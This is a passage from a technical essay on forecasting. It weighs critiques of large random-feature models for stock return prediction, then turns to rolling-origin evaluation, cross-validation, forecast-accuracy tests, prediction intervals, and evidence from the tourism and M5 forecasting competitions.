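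This leaves open whether the large model had learned from the data that momentum works. Nagel ran two further experiments to find out:

- Nagel added an artificial component to the returns so that rises tended to be followed by falls. A model that learned from the data should have stopped following momentum. The large model continued to put positive weights on recent returns, and its alpha became negative, with a t-value of −1.8.
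- Nagel rebuilt the covariates with randomly reversed monthly shocks. This destroyed much of their information about returns but preserved their persistence and the timing of their volatility. The strategy did almost as well as before, with a t-value of 2.2 for its alpha.

Nagel also calculated how well a model with 12,000 independent features could perform after training on 12 months of data. If the true relationship explained a sixth of the variance of returns, the annual Sharpe ratio would be about 0.02. Even with no noise in returns, it would be about 0.10, well below what Kelly and colleagues reported. This calculation is weaker evidence than the experiments, which used the actual random features. Those features overlap, so the model may learn faster than one with independent features.

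### Comparison with the historical average

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, used an even simpler benchmark, the average return over the same 12 months. They added a constant to the ridge regression, which the original model lacked. As the penalty increases, this regression's forecast approaches the 12-month average, so the benchmark is a limiting case of the model.

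The table shows their results for 1931–2020 with 12,000 features. The second column is the correlation between each strategy's returns and those of a strategy that uses the 12-month average as its forecast.

| Forecast | Correlation with the average's strategy | Sharpe ratio | Out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-month average | – | 0.43 | – |
| Features, no penalty | 0.86 | 0.45 | −1% |
| Features, penalty of 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0% |
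| Features, cross-validated penalty | 0.93 | 0.43 | −1% |
| Holding the market | – | 0.51 | – |

None of the models had a lower squared error than the 12-month average. None had a statistically significant alpha after controlling for the strategy based on that average. Since 1975 the strategies have done even worse, with Sharpe ratios of about 0.35, compared with 0.56 from holding the market. Elmore and Strauss (2025) similarly found that, with a large penalty, the forecasts had a correlation of 97.5% with the average of the past 12 months.

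The 12-month average is also an easy benchmark to beat. If the expected return never changed, estimating it from 12 months would add a twelfth of σ² to the expected squared error, while estimating it from many decades would add almost nothing. A model that matched the 12-month average would then have a squared error about 8% larger than that of the long-run average.

Guo and colleagues chose the cross-validated penalty each month by fitting the model to 11 months and testing it on the twelfth. In 48% of months, this procedure selected the largest available penalty, which removes nearly all influence of the features. They take this as a sign that the features contain no signal, but the error in a single month is a very noisy guide to the best penalty and may favour an extreme one by chance. Their results for fixed penalties are more convincing, because no penalty they tried gave a significant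 alpha with 12-month windows.

They also replaced the features in each window with features from a randomly chosen stretch of the record, which broke any link with the returns that followed. They repeated this 100 times, and about two-thirds of the scrambled versions had a higher Sharpe ratio than the real one.

#### The missing constant

The original model's lack of a constant affects its results. Over 12 months many features hardly change, so together they can act as a constant, and the regression uses them to reproduce part of the average return. When Guo and colleagues subtracted each feature's average to prevent this, the Sharpe ratio at a penalty of 1,000 fell from 0.46 to 0.12.

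*Limits To (Machine) Learning* (Chen, Kelly and Malamud, 2025) puts the out-of-sample R² of the best machine-learning models at 1–2% for monthly returns, measured against a forecast of zero. After scaling by recent volatility, monthly returns average about 0.16 with a standard deviation near 1, according to figures in Guo and colleagues. Always forecasting 0.16 would therefore give an R² of about 2% on this measure, although nobody knew the exact average in advance. So an R² of 1–2% against zero is not evidence that a model can tell good months from bad ones.

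The historical average explains only part of the original model. Without a constant and with a penalty of 1,000, the model's strategy had a correlation of only 0.50 with the strategy based on the historical average, and the remaining alpha had a t-value of 1.8, which is close to significant. Nagel's strategy, which also uses volatility, is therefore probably a better description of the original.

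### How much penalty the features need

Laguerre studied in theory when the same type of model can beat a forecast of zero. Below a certain penalty, the model does worse than that forecast however strong the signal is. Above it, the model needs a minimum ratio of signal to noise, which depends on the penalty and which Laguerre calls the frontier. A weaker signal requires a larger penalty. If the signal is spread evenly over all the directions in which the features can vary, no penalty is large enough.

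The signal must also be stronger if the relationship changes after the model is fitted. If the signal is weaker in the new data, the resulting damage grows with the number of features. Because Goyal and Welch's covariates have often lost their predictive power, this is evidence against always using the largest possible model.

Laguerre then estimated the minimum penalty from stock data and built a trading strategy on it. The strategy did better than one based on short-term reversals, which bets that recent winners will fall. This suggests that a strongly penalized model can have some value, but it doesn't show whether the model forecasts better than the historical average.

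Coqueret and Laguerre found that the original strategy's results depended heavily on the period. Its average return was about 4% a month over the full record, 0.5% in 1975–1989 and 7% in 2005–2019. An investor who tested it in one period could have been very wrong about its returns in the next. These are raw returns, which also depend on position sizes and the market's performance.

### Kelly and Malamud's replies

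In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly and Malamud (2025) argue that earlier criticisms have little bearing on either the theory or the empirical findings. Guo and colleagues later responded to several of their points.

Kelly and Malamud argue that leaving the constant out of the regressions is harmless because the average monthly return is only 0.007. Guo and colleagues reply that the regressions use returns scaled by volatility, whose average is 0.16 and clearly different from zero. Their result for the centred features also suggests that the omission mattered.

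The economist Daniel Buncic found that the advantage of large models disappears if the researcher averages the forecasts from many random draws of features before measuring performance. Kelly and Malamud reply that an average of many small models is itself a large model. They are right, because the average uses all the features from all the draws, so Buncic's test does not compare large models with small ones. But the test also shows that a forecaster can get the same benefit by averaging small models, which Kelly and Malamud call ensemble complexity.

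**Momentum as a benchmark.** They object that nobody used Nagel's volatility-scaled momentum strategy before he derived it from their model, so an investor could not have chosen it in advance. This is a good objection on the question of whether their strategy made money, but a weaker one against Nagel's claim about how the model works. It doesn't apply to Guo and colleagues, whose benchmark, the historical average, was standard long before the dispute.

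Kelly and Malamud ran a placebo test in which they replaced the covariates with artificial series that were equally persistent but contained no information about returns. The strategy then failed, which suggests that the real covariates had contributed something. Nagel points out that the artificial series had constant volatility, so the test also removed the volatility timing. When Nagel used artificial series that kept the changes in volatility, the strategy did nearly as well as with the real covariates. The real covariates therefore seem to have contributed mostly a measure of volatility.

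Kelly and Malamud distinguish a model's nominal complexity, the ratio of p to n, from its effective complexity, which also depends on shrinkage and is measured by the degrees of freedom defined earlier. A model with 12,000 features and 12 observations can use at most 12 degrees of freedom, and any ridge penalty reduces that number. With the cross-validated penalty, the model in Guo and colleagues' test typically used about 2.5, including one for the constant. Even without a penalty, choosing the exact fit with the smallest coefficients is a form of shrinkage, which Kelly and Malamud call implicit regularization.

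This explains why a model with 12,000 coefficients need not overfit badly. Critics use the same fact to argue that the model is really a small one, with 2.5 degrees of freedom, and so can't demonstrate the benefits of great complexity.

#### Limits to learning

Their most ambitious reply is that poor forecasts do not prove that returns are unpredictable, since the true relationship may be too complicated to learn from the available data. Chen, Kelly and Malamud turned this idea into a formula. In ridge regression and similar methods, each forecast is a weighted sum of past values of the target. Let L be the sum of the squared weights, averaged over the forecasts. Noise in the past values then adds σ²L to the forecast error, whatever the true relationship is, so the mean squared error must be at least σ²(1 + L) in a large sample. Rearranging gives a lower bound on R²*, the R² of someone who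 knew the true relationship:

$$R^2_{*}\;\ge\;\frac{R^2_{OS}+L}{1+L}$$

The benchmark for out-of-sample R² is again zero. If L is 0.3 and the model's out-of-sample R² is −4%, the bound is 0.26/1.3, or 20%. Noise alone should have produced an R² of −30%, so a result of −4% implies that the model learned something.

Chen, Kelly and Malamud applied the formula to the Goyal and Welch data. Their models had a negative out-of-sample R² for market returns, yet the bound implied that at least 20% of the variance was predictable in principle. They offer some support for the bound from other series. For the part of the Treasury bill rate that its previous value does not explain, the bound was 10%, and a more flexible model achieved an out-of-sample R² of 10%.

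The result for stock returns needs more caution because the formula assumes that the noise has the same variance in every period and is independent of the covariates. Stock returns are more volatile in some periods than in others, and one of the covariates measures their recent volatility. Nagel found that models of this type give past returns less weight when the covariates are volatile. If returns are also noisiest in those months, noise adds less to the error than σ²L, and the formula can indicate predictability where there is none. A figure of 20% would also be surprisingly high for a market in which investors have strong reasons to exploit any pattern.

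### Which claims survive

Double descent is real and appears in the formulas, in the simulations and in Guo and colleagues' stock data, where the error peaked when the number of features matched the number of months and fell as more features were added. A forecaster therefore shouldn't judge very large models by the disastrous results of models with p close to n. But in the stock data, the error fell toward that of the historical average and stayed slightly above it.

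The general case for large, strongly penalized models also still holds. A small model can omit important effects, and Nagel accepts that a large model with suitable shrinkage will often beat an arbitrarily small one. This agrees with the earlier evidence that shrinkage does better than selection when the signal is spread over many covariates. The gain still depends on the number of observations, and Nagel thinks even several decades of monthly returns may be too few to estimate complicated relationships.

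The claim that 12 months of data are enough to learn how 15 covariates predict the stock market does not hold up. Nagel reproduced the reported profits in the historical data, but the model would have followed recent returns whether or not they predicted anything. Following them happened to work in this market, mostly before the 1970s. Returns may still be much more predictable than any forecast has shown, but even if they are, forecasting them that well would take far more data.

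The planner could turn the 20 covariates into 12,000 random features and fit them to the 40 years of consumption. The forecast would be a weighted sum of past consumption, with the most weight on years whose covariates resembled today's. Those would mostly be the latest few years, since population and industrial output change slowly. Exponential smoothing gives a similar forecast without covariates.

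## Testing the chosen model on a short series

Suppose the planner's lasso has kept three of the 20 covariates. The planner now needs to know how well the same method forecasts years that had no influence on it. A short series has few years to set aside for this, because each year used for testing leaves one fewer for estimation.

### Forecasting the past one year at a time

The standard method is rolling-origin evaluation. The planner goes back to a past year, called the origin, forecasts the following year using only the data that existed at the time, then moves forward a year and repeats. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, describes this as an extension of holding out the end of the series, in which data move step by step from the test period into the estimation sample. With 40 yearly observations, the whole test could run as follows:

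1. Fix the benchmark and the error measure, for example the no-change forecast and the mean squared error.
2. Set aside years 35 to 40, and do not check how any model forecasts them.
3. Choose the origins. Here they are years 22 to 33, which give 12 forecasts, for years 23 to 34.
4. At the first origin, take years 1 to 22 and ignore everything later, including later revisions. Difference and scale the series using these 22 years alone.
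5. Screen the candidates, select covariates and choose the penalty, again using these 22 years alone.
6. Fit the model, forecast year 23, and record the model's error, the benchmark's error and the selected covariates.
7. Move the origin forward one year and repeat steps 4 to 6 from scratch, until year 34 has a forecast.
8. Compare the two mean squared errors over the 12 forecasts. If there are several competing methods, choose one now.
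9. Forecast years 35 to 40 with that method in the same way, once, and report the result even if it is disappointing.
10. Apply the method to all 40 years to forecast year 41.

Steps 4 and 5 keep the selection inside the test. If the planner first screened the candidates on all 40 years, useless covariates could pass the test, as DelSole's random series did in cross-validation. *Machine Learning and ARIMA Model Averaging for Adaptive Public Health Forecasting* (2026) applies the same rule to COVID-19 in Ontario. It forecasts the 12 weeks after each of 12 origins and uses only earlier data for preprocessing, constructing predictors and tuning.

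Step 9 is necessary because step 8 already used the 12 test years to choose a method. The best of several methods will have done well in those years partly by luck, so choosing a model and estimating its skill require separate data, as *Predictor selection* (Tippett, 2010) stresses. Validation scores also misled teams in the M5 competition, a contest to forecast retail sales.

No test can remove the influence of what the planner already knows. If the gas price is on the list of covariates because of a crisis in year 30, then year 30 has influenced the model, even in a calculation that uses data only up to year 22.

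*Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (Moretti, Marisca and colleagues, 2026) shows that researchers often credit a new design with gains that come from other differences between the models, such as their covariates or preprocessing. Similarly, a lasso that uses both past consumption and covariates might beat the no-change forecast only because it makes better use of past consumption, so the planner should also compare it with the same lasso without the covariates.

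#### How many past years to use

At each origin, the planner can use all earlier years (an expanding window) or only a fixed number of recent years, such as the latest 20 (a rolling window). According to *The cost of ensembling* (2025), most practitioners prefer the expanding window for short series because it uses the full record. Trying several window lengths and reporting the best is another form of search, which Inoue and Rossi (2011) examine in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*.

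Even with an expanding window, the early origins have few observations, so the test overstates the forecast error of large models. By the earlier formula, a least-squares regression on all 20 covariates has an expected squared error of 21σ² when fitted to 22 years, 2.7σ² with 33 years and 2.05σ² with all 40. The first few forecasts would dominate the average and push it far above the error expected in year 41. For a model with three covariates fixed in advance, the expected error falls only from 1.17σ² to 1.08σ² between 22 and 40 years, so the test overstates its error much less.

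### How hindcasts flattered El Niño models

A small leak of later data can change the result of a test. Climate scientists often judge their models by hindcasts, which are forecasts for past dates made after the event. Risbey, Squire and colleagues (2021), in *Standard assessments of climate forecast skill can be misleading*, reviewed the use of hindcasts for El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific.

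Climate models tend to drift too warm or too cold. Forecasters correct for this by subtracting the model's average for each calendar month and forecast length. Risbey and colleagues calculated this average for nine models in two ways. The "fair" version used forecasts from 1982–1998 to correct those from 1999 onward. The "unfair" version, common in published assessments, used the average over the test period, which nobody could have known in advance.

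For forecasts six months ahead, the unfair version was more accurate for eight of the nine models. For four of them, it was closer to the actual temperature in about 80% of comparisons. Cross-validation hardly helped, because even when Risbey and colleagues left out seven years around each forecast, the remaining years of the test period had nearly the same average.

The comparison was still unfair when every model received the same unfair correction, because some models gained more from it than others. Two models that ranked among the best with the unfair correction were among the worst with the fair one. With the fair correction, the climate models were generally no better than a simple regression on the current sea temperature.

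The results also depended on the choice of test period. In the later period, the climate models beat the regression at forecasting the start of an El Niño. When the researchers swapped the training and test periods, the two did about equally well. The models had drifted warmer in the later period, which helped them forecast a warming. There were also only about half a dozen El Niño starts to test.

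The planner would make the same mistake by measuring consumption as a deviation from its 40-year average before starting the test.

### When cross-validation is defensible

Rolling-origin evaluation gives the planner 12 test errors, from models fitted to between 22 and 33 years of data. Ordinary cross-validation with five randomly chosen groups would give 40, from models fitted to 32 years. But those models would use data from after the year being forecast, and usually from the years on either side of it.

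Testing a model on a year that falls between the years used to fit it does no harm if the years are independent and the relationship never changes. But suppose consumption was unusually high in years 19 to 21 for a reason that no covariate captures. A model fitted to years 19 and 21 can attribute the excess to any covariate that was also unusual at the time. It will then forecast year 20 well, and the measured error will be too low.

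Blocked cross-validation holds out groups of consecutive years, so only the years at the edges of a group have neighbours in the estimation sample. A stricter version also drops a few years on either side from the estimation sample. Dropping two on each side leaves 28 years for estimation when the group is in the middle of the record. Both versions still use later years to forecast earlier ones, so they assume that the relationship is stable over time.

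*A note on the validity of cross-validation* (Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo, 2018) showed that even ordinary cross-validation is valid for a model that uses only the target's own past, provided the model's errors are uncorrelated. If the lags capture all the dependence between years, each year's error is unrelated to the others, so the model can be trained on later years as well as earlier ones. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) therefore recommends ordinary cross-validation for short series, where the first forecast origins would have too little training data. It requires the series to be stationary, if necessary after differencing or removing a trend. It also requires the forecaster to check the errors for autocorrelation, because cross-validation underestimates the errors of a model that leaves autocorrelation in them.

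That result covers models without covariates. The same reasoning suggests that cross-validation is also acceptable with lagged covariates if the errors are uncorrelated and the relationship is stable, but 40 observations are hardly enough to confirm either condition. An autocorrelation estimated from 40 errors is typically off by about 0.16, so a true value of 0.3 could easily go unnoticed. For non-stationary series, *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* favours tests in time order, though these can't account for a break that comes after the last observation.

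The planner can therefore use cross-validation, preferably blocked, to choose the penalty in step 5, and judge the method by rolling-origin evaluation. Cross-validation alone may add little to an information criterion. Tippett used several methods and 42 winters of data to choose among four small models of winter temperature at points around the world. Leave-one-out cross-validation, AIC and AICc led to the same choice at 90% of the points.

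### How many forecasts a test needs

Twelve forecasts can prove very little. Suppose one covariate contributes s to consumption, with variance S, and the planner knows its coefficient exactly. The model misses by the noise ε, and the benchmark, which ignores the covariate, misses by s + ε. The benchmark's squared error minus the model's is

$$d=(s+\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2=s^2+2s\varepsilon$$

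The average of d is S, which is the true gain from the covariate. If s and ε are independent and Gaussian, the variance of d is 2S² from the first term plus 4Sσ² from the second. Over m independent forecasts, the expected gain divided by its standard error is

$$\frac{S\sqrt{m}}{\sqrt{4S\sigma^2+2S^2}}$$

Setting this ratio to 2, roughly the usual threshold for significance, gives

$$m=\frac{16\sigma^2}{S}+8$$

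If the covariate removes signal variance equal to 5% of σ², the planner needs 328 forecasts to reach an expected ratio of 2. With 12 forecasts, the expected ratio is about 0.4, and the model with the useful covariate would do worse than the benchmark about 35% of the time. The covariate would have to account for 80% of the variance of consumption to reach a ratio of 2 with 12 forecasts.

Even with 328 forecasts, the result would be significant only about half the time, because the observed ratio varies around 2. An 80% chance of a significant result requires about 640 forecasts. If the planner has to estimate the coefficient from 40 years of data, estimation error cancels about half of the gain, and a ratio of 2 requires more than 2,000 forecasts.

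Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, studied the same question by simulating pairs of forecast-error series with equal true mean squared errors and recording how far apart their sample mean squared errors were by chance. The table uses his results to show how much a model must reduce mean squared error for the improvement to be significant at the 5% level. These figures are for errors that are independent over time and pairs of forecasts that tend to err in the same direction.

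| Forecasts | Errors correlated 0.5 | Errors correlated 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 41% |
| 20 | 49% | 29% |
| 40 | 37% | 21% |
| 80 | 28% | 15% |
| 160 | 20% | 11% |

A difference in accuracy between two forecasts is easier to detect when their errors are highly correlated, because the noise that both forecasts miss cancels in the comparison. Ashley concluded that it typically takes more than 100 forecasts to establish a 20% reduction in forecast error.

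A long test can also be inconclusive if the difference in accuracy is small. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) compares neural networks with a no-change forecast of the S&P 500 share index over 966 trading days. The no-change forecast had a slightly lower error, but the difference was not significant. The study attributes this to low statistical power and does not take it as evidence that the forecasts were equally accurate.

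### The Diebold–Mariano test

Forecasters usually test a difference in accuracy with a method that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. The test needs only the two sets of forecast errors. For m forecasts made h periods ahead, the statistic is

$$\mathrm{DM}=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\big(\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_k\big)/m}}$$

where d̄ is the average difference in squared errors, γ̂₀ is the variance of the differences, and γ̂ₖ is the covariance between differences k periods apart. The covariances matter because forecasts several years ahead overlap, so one surprise affects several of them. For forecasts one year ahead the sum disappears, and the statistic is simply the average gain divided by its standard error. In a large sample, a value beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level.

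In a small sample, this threshold is too low. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) uses a common correction, which multiplies the statistic by

$$\sqrt{\frac{m+1-2h+h(h-1)/m}{m}}$$

and compares it with Student's t distribution, which has wider tails than the Gaussian. With 12 forecasts, the uncorrected statistic then has to exceed 2.30 for forecasts one year ahead and 3.11 for forecasts four years ahead.

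Autocorrelation in forecast errors can still produce false findings of a difference in accuracy. Coroneo and Iacone (2020), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, simulated equally accurate forecasts with strongly autocorrelated errors. With 120 forecasts, the standard test found a difference 13% of the time instead of 5%, and with 40 forecasts it found one even more often. They correct for this by allowing for autocorrelation even in forecasts one period ahead, and by raising the threshold for significance because the variance estimate is uncertain.

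They applied both versions to a survey of American professional forecasters. For the current quarter's unemployment rate in 2007–2016, the standard statistic was 2.83, which suggests that the professionals clearly beat a no-change forecast. The corrected statistic was 1.81, which was not significant. The formula gives no result when the estimated variance is negative, which can happen in small samples for forecasts several periods ahead, as Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) found in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*.

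The planner's choice of test period can also bias the result. *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation* (Hansen and Timmermann, 2012) considers a researcher who tries every starting date between 10% and 90% of the way through the record and reports the most favourable result. If the model has one useless extra coefficient, a test at the 5% level wrongly shows an improvement about 15% of the time. These false findings come mostly from short test periods at the end of the record, while real improvements are easiest to detect with long test periods. The planner therefore fixes the origins in step 3.

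Out-of-sample tests still protect better against useless covariates than in-sample comparisons. In a later comment, Hansen and Timmermann (2015) point out that it takes a much wider search to find a useless model that significantly beats the benchmark out of sample than in sample, because estimation error puts the larger model at a disadvantage.

### Signs of an overfitted model

Since a formal test on 12 forecasts will rarely settle the matter, the planner should also look at the records from step 6 for warning signs:

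- The out-of-sample error is far above the in-sample error. With three covariates fixed in advance and 40 observations, the expected ratio of the squared errors is about 1.2. A ratio of 3 would be hard to explain by chance, and suggests that the planner found the covariates by searching or that the relationship changed.
- A coefficient changes sign between the first and second halves of the record. This is weak evidence for any one covariate. A useless one changes sign half the time, but one whose true coefficient is twice its standard error does so about 15% of the time.
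- The selected covariates change from one origin to the next, as they did in Pesaran and Smith's inflation forecasts. A swap between two nearly identical gas prices is harmless, but replacing the gas price with population is not.
- Most of the gain comes from one episode. The planner can plot the running total of the differences in squared error, or leave out the best year and recalculate the average.

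The Diebold–Mariano test can miss changes in relative accuracy because it averages over the whole period. *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (2024) explains that the test may have no power if one forecast is better early on and the other later. The fluctuation test, which compares the forecasts over a moving window, can detect such reversals. But very short windows produce false findings and longer ones reduce power, so 12 forecasts are too few for the fluctuation test.

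### Prediction intervals that allow for model choice

Overfitting also makes a forecast look more certain than it is. If the planner fits all 20 covariates and bases a 95% interval on the typical in-sample error, the interval will contain next year's consumption only about two-thirds of the time. Searching for covariates lowers the in-sample error further, which makes the interval even narrower.

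Qu, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Prediction Intervals for Model Averaging*, propose intervals that take the choice of model into account. They use conformal inference, which asks whether a possible outcome would fit in with the past errors. For the planner, a 95% interval for year 41 would work as follows:

1. Pick a possible value for consumption in year 41 and add it to the data as if it had happened.
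2. Refit every model to the 41 years and recalculate the weights for averaging them.
3. Calculate the error of the averaged model in each of the 41 years.
4. Keep the value if at least two of the other 40 errors are as large as the error in year 41, ignoring signs.
5. Repeat for other possible values. The values kept form the interval.

Year 41 influences the coefficients and weights in the same way as every other year, so its error is comparable with theirs even if the model overfits. The method doesn't require any of the models to be correct. If the order of the observations doesn't matter, as with a random sample of houses, the interval has at least a 95% chance of containing the outcome, however small the sample.

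For time series, the guarantee holds only approximately, in long stationary records where the coefficients and weights stabilize. Selecting a single model gives it all the weight, so the weights may not stabilize if the selection keeps changing. In simulations designed to resemble equity premium forecasting, the intervals had close to the intended coverage with 100 observations and came closer with 200, but the planner has only 40.

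Qu and colleagues also applied the method to the real equity premium, using 20 of the variables from Goyal and colleagues' study. They put each variable in its own regression and averaged the 20 forecasts. Coverage was close to the intended level, and equal weights gave more accurate forecasts than estimated weights.

With only 12 annual forecasts, the planner can hardly check the coverage of a 95% interval. A correct one would miss 0.6 times on average, and an interval that covers only 90% would have no misses 28% of the time. In the words of the full title of *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026), "the number of exceedances [here, misses] is the sample size". An 80% interval is easier to check because it should miss 2.4 times on average over the 12 years.

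## What forecasting competitions show about added covariates

With 12 test forecasts, the planner can hardly tell whether covariates help. Forecasting competitions compare methods on hundreds or thousands of series, so luck on any one series matters much less. Several competitions have included covariates, with mixed results.

### Tourism

*The tourism forecasting competition* (Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues, 2011) compared methods on 366 monthly, 427 quarterly and 518 yearly series from tourism bodies and earlier studies. Some methods used only a series' own past values, while others added economic covariates, such as growth in the visitors' home countries. The methods without covariates were more accurate, and for the yearly series even the no-change forecast was hard to beat.

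The blog post *Tourism competition data* explains that the organisers were not free to release the covariates, so other researchers can't easily find out why the covariates failed. In their later study of tourism forecasting, Athanasopoulos and colleagues point to the difficulty of forecasting the economic variables first. Estimation error probably contributed too, since by the earlier formula, fitting 20 coefficients to 15 years of quarterly data raises the expected squared error by about half the noise variance.

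The later study tried to make the covariates useful by entering only their past values and by averaging over many selections. It covered quarterly arrivals in Australia from six countries between 1981 and 2012. The economic covariates were the cost of visiting Australia, the cost of visiting New Zealand instead, income in the home country, and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates there. The averaging method, bootstrap aggregation or bagging, works as follows:

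1. Draw blocks of consecutive quarters at random from the record, allowing repeats, to make an artificial record.
2. Select covariates and estimate their coefficients on the artificial record.
3. Apply the resulting model to the latest real data to get a forecast.
4. Repeat many times and combine the forecasts. The usual choice is the average, but here the median did slightly better.

If a covariate passes the selection test in half of the artificial records, averaging gives it about half its usual weight, so bagging turns all-or-nothing selection into a form of shrinkage.

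The table shows how much each model reduced the average percentage error compared with the seasonal naive forecast. For both models with economic covariates, the researchers chose the covariates by a backward search with a significance test at the 1% level.

| Quarters ahead | Own past only | Covariates, selected once | Covariates, with bagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 23% | 31% |
| 2 | 20% | 18% | 24% |
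| 3 | 22% | 13% | 18% |
| 4 | 22% | 15% | 20% |

Without bagging, adding economic covariates made the forecasts worse at every horizon. With bagging, the model with these covariates had about 7% lower error than the model without them for the next quarter and 5% lower error for the one after, but higher error for three and four quarters ahead. This pattern is plausible because today's exchange rate is less closely related to arrivals a year from now than to arrivals next quarter.

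All the models in the table use the same lags of past arrivals, so the comparison isolates the covariates better than most. But the researchers did not bag the model without covariates, so some of the gain may come from averaging. When they repeated the comparison without Japan and New Zealand, some of the bagged models did better at longer horizons too. They had good reasons to consider these countries unusual, since the seasonal naive forecast did badly for Japan, where arrivals had been falling for years, and no regression could beat it for New Zealand. However, they removed the two countries after seeing the results, so the improved figures are less reliable than those in the table.

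*Does the Combination of Models with Different Explanatory Variables Improve Tourism Forecasting Performance?* adds some support for averaging. In forecasts of visitors to the United Kingdom from seven countries, combining models that used different covariates generally improved accuracy.

#### The second competition

Covariates helped more in a second competition, in 2023, on the recovery of Chinese tourism after the pandemic. The 24 teams received data up to February 2023 and forecast Chinese arrivals in 20 destinations from August 2023 to July 2024. *A review of the second tourism forecasting competition for post-pandemic recovery* (Song, Li and Wu, 2026) reports that combinations of models generally beat single models and that covariates improved accuracy.

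The winners of the main contest used covariates sparingly. Li and Ruan (2026), in *Recovery-Informed Forecasting Strategy Enhancement*, describe three stages:

1. They forecast the end point, July 2024, with 13 models and three combinations of them. The models used only arrivals from before the pandemic, and the forecasters then scaled the result down by a judgement of how far each destination would have recovered.
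2. They estimated the starting point, June 2023, with the help of flight data and counts of searches on Baidu, a Chinese search engine.
3. They joined the two points with curves of several shapes.

The flight and search data therefore affected only the estimate of how far travel had recovered at the start. Those months were over or nearly over when the teams submitted their forecasts, so nobody had to forecast the covariates. The official arrival figures were also unusually uninformative, because arrivals had collapsed for three years and the figures could not show how fast travel was returning. The series in the first competition, by contrast, mostly came from ordinary times.

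Yang, Fan and colleagues, in *Search query and tourism forecasting during the pandemic*, used the lasso to forecast daily tourism demand in 74 countries in 2020. They found that adding Google search data did not generally improve the forecasts, though it could help in some countries.

### Retail sales: the M5 competition

The largest test of covariates was the M5 competition of 2020, in which teams forecast daily unit sales at Walmart. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes its design and results. The data covered 3,049 products in each of ten stores, or 30,490 series. Teams first received 1,913 days of sales, then another 28 days, and had to forecast the next 28.

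The covariates included holidays and other events, weekly selling prices, and the days on which each state allowed purchases with SNAP benefits, which are federal food aid. The organisers treat the SNAP days as promotions, although they are not discounts. Stores know the holidays and SNAP days in advance and set their own prices, so a retailer has much less need to forecast its covariates than a tourism economist does.

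The organisers also added up the product-store series into totals for products, departments, stores, states and the whole company, and scored the forecasts at 12 levels. They divided each method's root mean squared error by that of a one-day-ahead no-change forecast on past data and gave more weight to series with higher revenue, so a lower score is better.

Two pairs of benchmark methods show what the covariates contributed. The methods in each pair were the same except that one also used the number of states allowing SNAP purchases on a given day, from zero to three, and an indicator for special events.

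| Level | Smoothing | Smoothing with covariates | ARIMA | ARIMA with covariates | Bottom-up smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total sales | 0.470 | 0.350 | 0.615 | 0.374 | 0.426 |
| Product category | 0.530 | 0.438 | 0.656 | 0.459 | 0.478 |
| Store | 0.664 | 0.627 | 0.753 | 0.638 | 0.580 |
| Product | 1.029 | 1.026 | 1.027 | 1.019 | 1.012 |
| Product in one store | 0.915 | 0.917 | 0.910 | 0.912 | 0.915 |
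| Average of all 12 levels | 0.720 | 0.679 | 0.796 | 0.691 | 0.671 |

The covariates reduced the average error of exponential smoothing by 5.7% and that of ARIMA by 13%. For total sales, the reductions were 25.5% and 39%. The score is based on root mean squared error, so exponential smoothing's mean squared error for total sales fell by about 45%, a very large gain for two covariates. At the product-store level, both methods did very slightly worse with the covariates.

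The benchmarks' design explains part of this pattern. These four methods forecast only total sales, then divided the total among the products according to their shares in the last 28 days. A SNAP day therefore raised the forecast for paint and toys by the same percentage as the forecast for bread, although people can use the benefits only for food. A model that estimated the effect separately for food might have been somewhat more accurate at the lower levels. The improvement would still have been limited, because daily sales of one product in one store are mostly zeros and small numbers, and most of their variation is noise.

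The last column shows bottom-up exponential smoothing without covariates, which forecasts each product-store series separately and then adds up the forecasts. Its average error was about 1% below that of exponential smoothing with covariates. It did worse for total sales and product categories but better at the store level. The choice of which series to forecast therefore mattered about as much as the covariates did. For ARIMA without covariates, however, the bottom-up version had a higher average error (0.908) than the version that forecast only the total (0.796).

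There was little risk of overfitting in these comparisons, because two coefficients fitted to 1,900 independent days would add only about 0.1% to the noise variance. The result shows that two well-chosen covariates with known future values can improve forecasts of a long series, but it is weak evidence about forecasts with 20 candidate covariates and 40 observations.

The SNAP covariate may have helped so much because the benchmarks could not learn the same pattern from past sales. Many states pay the benefits over about ten days of each month. The benchmarks allowed only for a weekly cycle, so they would miss a rise in sales that recurred on the same dates every month.

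#### How simple smoothing compared with the entries

The competition attracted 5,507 teams, and the winner's average error was 22.4% below that of bottom-up smoothing. But only 415 teams, or 7.5%, beat that benchmark with the entry they had chosen for the final scoring. Another 257 teams had an entry that beat the benchmark but were judged on one that did not. Makridakis and colleagues suspect that misleading validation scores led these teams to choose weaker entries.

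Fewer teams made an avoidable mistake than these figures suggest. Teams submitted 16 entries each on average, and which one did best on the final 28 days was partly luck, so no validation method could have identified it every time. Most of the 50 leading teams whose methods are known tested their models on at least the last four 28-day periods. The winner also checked how much the errors varied between periods, and combined two types of model because one was more accurate on average and the other more stable.

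Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, thinks the strength of the simple benchmark, bottom-up smoothing, is under-appreciated. By mean squared error, the winning method was more accurate than this benchmark on only 58.5% of the series, and the benchmark beat all five prize-winning methods on 19.3% of the series. The official score gave more weight to series with high revenue, so the winners had reason to concentrate on those.

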